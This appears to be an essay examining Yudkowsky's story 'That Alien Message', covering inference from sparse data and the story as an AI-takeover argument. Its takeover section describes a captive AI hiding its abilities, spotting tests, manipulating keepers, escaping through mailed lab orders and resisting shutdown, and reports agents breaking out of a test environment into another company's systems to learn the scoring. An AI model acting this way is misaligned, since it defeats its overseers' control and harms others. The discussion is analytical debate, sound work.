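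The main problem is that a webcam cannot isolate gravity. Newton's law has every mass attracting every other, yet two apples dropped side by side fall in parallel. Two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, so each accelerates toward the other at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². (titotal gives an acceleration about ten times too small, and the slip carries over into two other figures. Alone in empty space, the apples would collide after about 30 hours, not five days, and in the first ten seconds each would move about 13 ångströms, not one.)

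Even with the correction, a webcam could not detect the gravitational attraction between the apples. Over three frames, each apple would move about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres toward the other, less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about seven billion times the force. Averaging over many videos might not help, because the air flowing around two apples could also push them together. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, he needed balls of about 160 kg, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

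Many other explanations also fit the frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might simply accelerate downward by nature. Explaining the fall by attraction between masses requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. titotal thinks a preference for simple theories would count heavily against such a body. The grass is no better, since its shape depends on its density and internal structure, neither of which the camera shows. And to choose Einstein over Newton, astronomers needed precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight bending around the Sun. (Mercury's anomaly is 43 arcseconds a century, not the 38 in the post.)

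The spaceship is an awkward example for a critic because Einstein started from a similar thought. He noticed that someone in a closed, accelerating box would see objects of different mass fall together, as they do under gravity. So the two apples falling in parallel, which titotal counts as evidence against Newton's law, could also lead a mind to think about gravity as Einstein did. That is still far from his equations, but it makes the weaker claim, that general relativity would be one candidate among many, a little easier to believe.

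Near the end, titotal reveals that both of the post's pictures were generated by software that contained neither theory of gravity. A mind that inferred general relativity from them would be inferring something that played no part in making them. Some readers replied that the people who wrote the software live in a universe with real apples, so even a fake apple provides some weak evidence about real physics.

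### Simplicity, light and the camera

Several replies questioned whether Newton's theory should start with a higher probability than general relativity. One commenter argued that an observed inverse-square force fits both theories equally well, and that Newton's seems simpler partly because people learn flat space first and don't count its assumptions as added complexity. The physicist objected that Newtonian gravity takes far less code to simulate. But an equation can be short to state and slow to solve, and Solomonoff's prior depends only on the length of the program.

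The physicist and the commenter ended up fairly close to agreement. The physicist accepted that general relativity might be the simplest theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, including Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism and the constant speed of light, but a mind with only three frames knows none of that. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim.

The mind might get the missing physics from light. An apple in sunlight reflects a spectrum, and lenses bend different colours by different amounts. A good enough record of this might suggest the laws of electromagnetism, which lead toward relativity. But a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, so it loses the fine spectral lines, and many different spectra produce the same three numbers. A spectrograph would make this route much more plausible.

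The remaining dispute was about how long the right hypothesis is. One reader guessed that the laws of physics would fit in less than a kilobyte, while a single 1280 × 720 colour frame takes up about 2.8 megabytes uncompressed. Another pointed out that the bridge rule and the description of the planet and the apple take far more bits than the laws. AIXI penalises each bit of the bridge rule as much as each bit of the laws, so it might favour more complicated laws that make the camera easier to describe. The first reader guessed that a megabyte would cover the bridge rule and that a gigabyte of video might be enough. Nobody calculated either of these guesses, and much of the 2.8 megabytes in a frame is redundancy or noise.

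titotal draws a broader conclusion, that even a very intelligent mind cannot replace the experiments that separated one variable from another. This is right about the apple but too strong as a general rule. Newton's evidence for universal gravitation came largely from planets and moons that nobody could experiment on. Their orbits happened to vary distance over a wide range with almost no friction, so nature had isolated the variables already. When a reader brought up how much astronomers infer from faint light, the physicist replied that they rely on laws that people first established through experiments on Earth. That is often true, and it means that passive data go furthest when someone has already done the experiments. Without them, a mind has to hope that whatever it happens to be watching varies the right thing.

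### Machines that predict orbits

Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues tested a version of the claim in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, which should have been easy if it had organized what it knew around Newton's law. It predicted the forces poorly, and when the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got nonsensical laws that changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

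A network can do this because predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the force behind it. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who has seen enough of an ellipse can work out the rest.

Ziming Liu and colleagues responded in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) by changing how a transformer learns. When they had it predict positions as continuous quantities and trained it on slightly noisy paths, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted its input to the most recent positions, it developed internal quantities that corresponded to Newtonian forces. The reason is much the same as with the apple. A network given only the last two positions cannot fit an ellipse, so it needs something equivalent to the acceleration to predict the next position.

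Both studies used orbits as data, and their results differed because the researchers built different assumptions, or priors in Bayesian terms, into the networks. The first network's failure therefore doesn't show that the orbits lacked the information, and it doesn't limit what a reasoner that weighs every hypothesis could infer. The second network succeeded, so the orbits held enough information for a learner with suitable assumptions, but the researchers chose those assumptions knowing which law they hoped to find.

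Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a test closer to Yudkowsky's example: train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The training texts would have to exclude later editions and editors' notes, which could give the answer away. Success would be strong evidence that physicists had the data they needed years before most of them saw what it implied. But the model would have read centuries of experimental results, so this would test Yudkowsky's claim about Einstein but not his claim about the apple.

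## The story as an argument about AI takeover

Someone can reject the claim about the falling apple and still find the second half of *That Alien Message* alarming, because an AI that has read most of what people have written doesn't need to infer anything from an apple. The second half adds that a captive mind has plenty of time to plan, can hide how clever it is, can learn to manipulate its keepers, and can turn knowledge into physical power with almost no trial and error.

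### How the humans get out

Having time to plan depends only on speed. A person of ordinary ability who lived 1,900 years in each of our seconds could spend lifetimes on every sentence they sent us. But the aliens control the simulation's speed, and could remove the humans' advantage by pausing it whenever they wanted to think. They never do, because they don't know they are in a contest.

Playing dumb doesn't take much inference either. The humans need to know roughly what the aliens expect of them, and they need the aliens not to examine the simulated world. The aliens apparently never do, even though it runs on their own computer. AI developers do inspect their models' internals, though so far imperfectly. Knowing when it is being tested also helps a captive play dumb. In *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release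 Anthropic model almost always considered that it might be in a test.

Manipulation requires inference, and the humans in the story start with only silent video. A real AI could learn from large amounts of writing, including psychology, fiction and private quarrels, so the early objection that a falling rock reveals little about the minds of the AI's owners is weaker here. Persuasion may not even require superhuman ability. One commenter brought up Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, in which he played a captive AI over a text channel and tried to persuade another person to release him. He won three of the five games he has described, but he kept the conversations secret, so nobody can tell how he won or whether the same methods would work on a trained guard.

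The story relies most on inference when the humans gain physical power. They spend about a century, which is a twentieth of a second for the aliens, solving the aliens' version of protein folding (predicting what shape a chain of amino acids will take). They send hidden orders to laboratories and pay an alien the equivalent of a million dollars, in stolen computer money, to mix some vials that come in the mail. The proteins assemble themselves into tiny machines, which build successively better ones, and no batch fails.

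Yudkowsky described the same route without the aliens in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. He noted there that some DNA laboratories advertised a 72-hour turnaround, which may be where the story's three days come from.

A commenter named Phillip Huggan proposed blocking this route by X-raying the mail and monitoring every laboratory. Another commenter, Patrick, replied that proteins were only the first way out that Yudkowsky had thought of, and that blocking them was like banning box cutters on planes to stop terrorism. Patrick's point is fair, but any other route to new technology would also have to work with very little testing.

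### From the foom debate to the film

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued online about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". They later published the debate as a book. Two of Yudkowsky's posts from that December link to the story. *Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that an AI that redesigns its own thinking will probably either stall or take off, and is very unlikely to progress at a human pace. *Hard Takeoff*, posted the next day, lists resources that such an AI might suddenly be able to exploit.

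One resource is speed. Yudkowsky compares neurons, which fire at most about 100 times a second, with processors that run at two billion cycles a second. The ratio is 20 million, although a processor cycle does far less than a thought. The ratio in the story is 3,000 times larger still. Another resource is the experimental data that humans have collected but not used efficiently. This is a more practical version of the claim about inference, because if scientists have overlooked a lot in their own results, an AI could make a burst of discoveries before it ran a single experiment.

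The commenter luzr thought Yudkowsky expected an AI to "just sit down in the cellar and think" and then take over the world. Luzr argued that internet access would give an AI only existing knowledge, and that the AI would still have to test its ideas, sometimes with equipment on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider. Someone replied that Yudkowsky expected an AI to need observations, but far fewer than people assume. In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks whether slow instruments and machinery would hold back a faster thinker.

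Others made the whole argument more confidently. In a comment on *Q&A with Michael Littman on Risks from AI* (2011), cousin_it, who had criticized the protein folding in the story, wrote that a machine could pose an extinction risk without being able to talk, since it could probably work out physics from very little data, solve protein folding by computation, and develop nanotechnology before humans did.

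Yudkowsky brought the slow aliens to a much larger audience in 2023. In an article for TIME that March, he asked readers to picture a hostile AI as "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds", in a world of creatures it finds stupid and slow. On Lex Fridman's podcast the same month, he imagined aliens who keep the Earth in a jar, where people get 100 years to think for every alien hour. These people think nearly 900,000 times faster than the aliens, compared with 60 billion times in the original story. They have plenty of data because the jar is connected to the aliens' internet from the start. Both versions keep the original's fast, intelligent minds but drop the limit on how much data they receive.

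The Rational Animations film of September 2024 restores the trickle of data but makes the plot easier to accept. Frost's script, which Yudkowsky reviewed, replaces the passage about the apple and general relativity with a scene in which old people explain to children that four grids contained about 16 million bits and that each bit can at most halve one's uncertainty. The humans wait a few thousand years, rather than a million, to be able to reply. A million years of human work takes 167 minutes of the aliens' time, so the humans are about 3 billion times faster.

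The script also gives the humans a motive for leaving their simulation. In the original, they worry about crashing it by accident, but Yudkowsky never says why they want to leave. In the film, they realize that the aliens could switch them off on purpose, and decide they will be in danger as long as they stay.

### Objections to the comparison

The film needed a motive because readers had noticed that the story lacked one. In the original thread, a commenter called Unknown thought that real humans in this position might want to get out of the box but would have no interest in destroying their simulators, and would probably be happy to cooperate. iwdw replied that people who wanted to survive in the long run would need control of the computers they ran on, since they couldn't count on the aliens to move those computers out of the way of an asteroid, for example. This is a decent argument that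 the humans would want power over the aliens' world, but it assumes that they care about surviving. The story can't show whether an AI would care about that, or about anything else that conflicts with human interests.

But an AI can break out without hating anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. They did this mainly to learn how the test was scored, as far as the evaluator METR could tell in its *Brief Independent Investigation of Agents' Behavior, Reasoning and Collaboration* (August 2026).

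Speed is the easiest part of the comparison to attack. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagined powerful AI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is close to Yudkowsky's premise. But Amodei's geniuses work 10 to 100 times faster than people. At 100 times, the story's three days would give them 300 days to think, not half a billion years. Millions of them could work at once, which makes up for some of the difference, but a million planners can't make a plan go a million times faster if each step depends on the last.

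In the replies to Frost's script on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal raised a different problem. The aliens have never dealt with a simulated civilization before, whereas the developers of a superintelligence will already have dealt with many weaker AIs and caught some of them misbehaving. In titotal's version, the aliens' first message warns that the last civilization they contacted tampered with the aliens' internet and got some aliens killed, and that they will delete the humans' universe if the humans try anything.

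This seems to me the best of the objections, because it changes what the keepers know.

 Warnings help only if the keepers act on them, though, and a later AI could read about how people caught the earlier ones.

The story's defenders mostly don't claim it is realistic. When one commenter warned against updating on fiction, TheOtherDave answered that its main value is to counteract a common habit of treating "I can't easily think of how X could possibly be true" as evidence against X. A reader of the film script agreed with titotal that the analogy was poor but thought it a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" for the danger from very superhuman AIs that had the wrong goals and faced no serious countermeasures. For someone who thinks a mind on a computer could never hurt anybody, the story can do little more than describe one possible way it could, and it can't show how likely that is.

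### The need for experiments

*Machines of Loving Grace* lists several limits on what extra intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take time. Some fields lack data, such as particle physics, where physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner. Chaotic systems are very hard to predict far ahead. Laws and human habits slow progress, and a few physical limits are absolute.

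Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by inventing faster experiments. He guesses that AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. That would be extraordinary, but it is a tenfold speedup from AI that thinks up to a hundred times faster than humans.

Simulation is the obvious way to avoid experiments, and the story's humans use it. In *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023), titotal, who simulates materials for a living, argues that simulation has severe limits. An exact quantum description of N electrons depends on 3N coordinates. With only ten grid points per coordinate, a computer would have to store 10³ᴺ numbers, which is 10³⁰ for the ten electrons in a water molecule. Chemists therefore use approximations, which can be badly wrong. The most common ones put silicon's band gap, the energy that frees an electron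 to conduct, at around 0.6 electronvolts, while the measured value is about 1.1. A superintelligence would presumably find better approximations, but it would still want measurements to learn where they fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares return to tiny machines in the online supplement to their 2025 book. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* points out that every living cell is full of them. One protein, ATP synthase, uses a flow of protons to turn a rotor, much like a water wheel, and another, kinesin, carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells. These examples are a good answer to anyone who thinks such machines are impossible, but a weaker one to the objection about experiments, because evolution arrived at them through billions of years of trial and error. In the book's takeover scenario, the AI works through people and their laboratories before it has advanced machinery of its own.

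### Protein folding

Protein folding allows a direct comparison with the story, because an AI has since largely solved one part of the problem. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It learned to do this from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive opened in 1971, rather than by reasoning from the laws of physics. Repeating those measurements would cost about $17 billion, based on a common estimate of roughly $100,000 per structure. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, which show what changes to the chain have survived natural selection.

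AlphaFold supports what Yudkowsky wrote in *Hard Takeoff* about unused data. The structures and sequences were publicly available, and they contained enough information to derive a method of prediction that biologists had spent decades looking for. But AlphaFold needed an enormous amount of data, so it isn't evidence that a mind could do the same with a handful of papers. It doesn't rule that out either, because physics alone determines how a protein folds, and a reasoner with a good enough understanding of physics and enough computing power could in principle work out the result.

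The story's humans also have to design new proteins, which is harder than predicting the shapes of natural ones. In 2023 the biochemist David Baker's group reported that 19% of the binding proteins it had designed with the program RFdiffusion worked in the laboratory, about a hundred times the rate of its older method. If a machine needed ten new parts, and each independently had a 19% chance of working, the chance that all ten worked the first time would be 0.19¹⁰, or about one in 16 million. For an even chance, each part would have to work 93% of the time.

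A designer could instead order 20 versions of each part. The chance of getting at least one working version of each of the ten parts would then be about 86%, but finding out which versions worked would take an experiment. Better design tools reduce the number of rounds of experiment, perhaps to very few, but the story requires three generations of machines in a row to be built without any.

Mathematics has no such bottleneck, since a computer can check a proof as soon as someone writes it down. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in November 2026 people used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In the laboratory sciences, testing seems to be falling behind. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British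 scientists. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.
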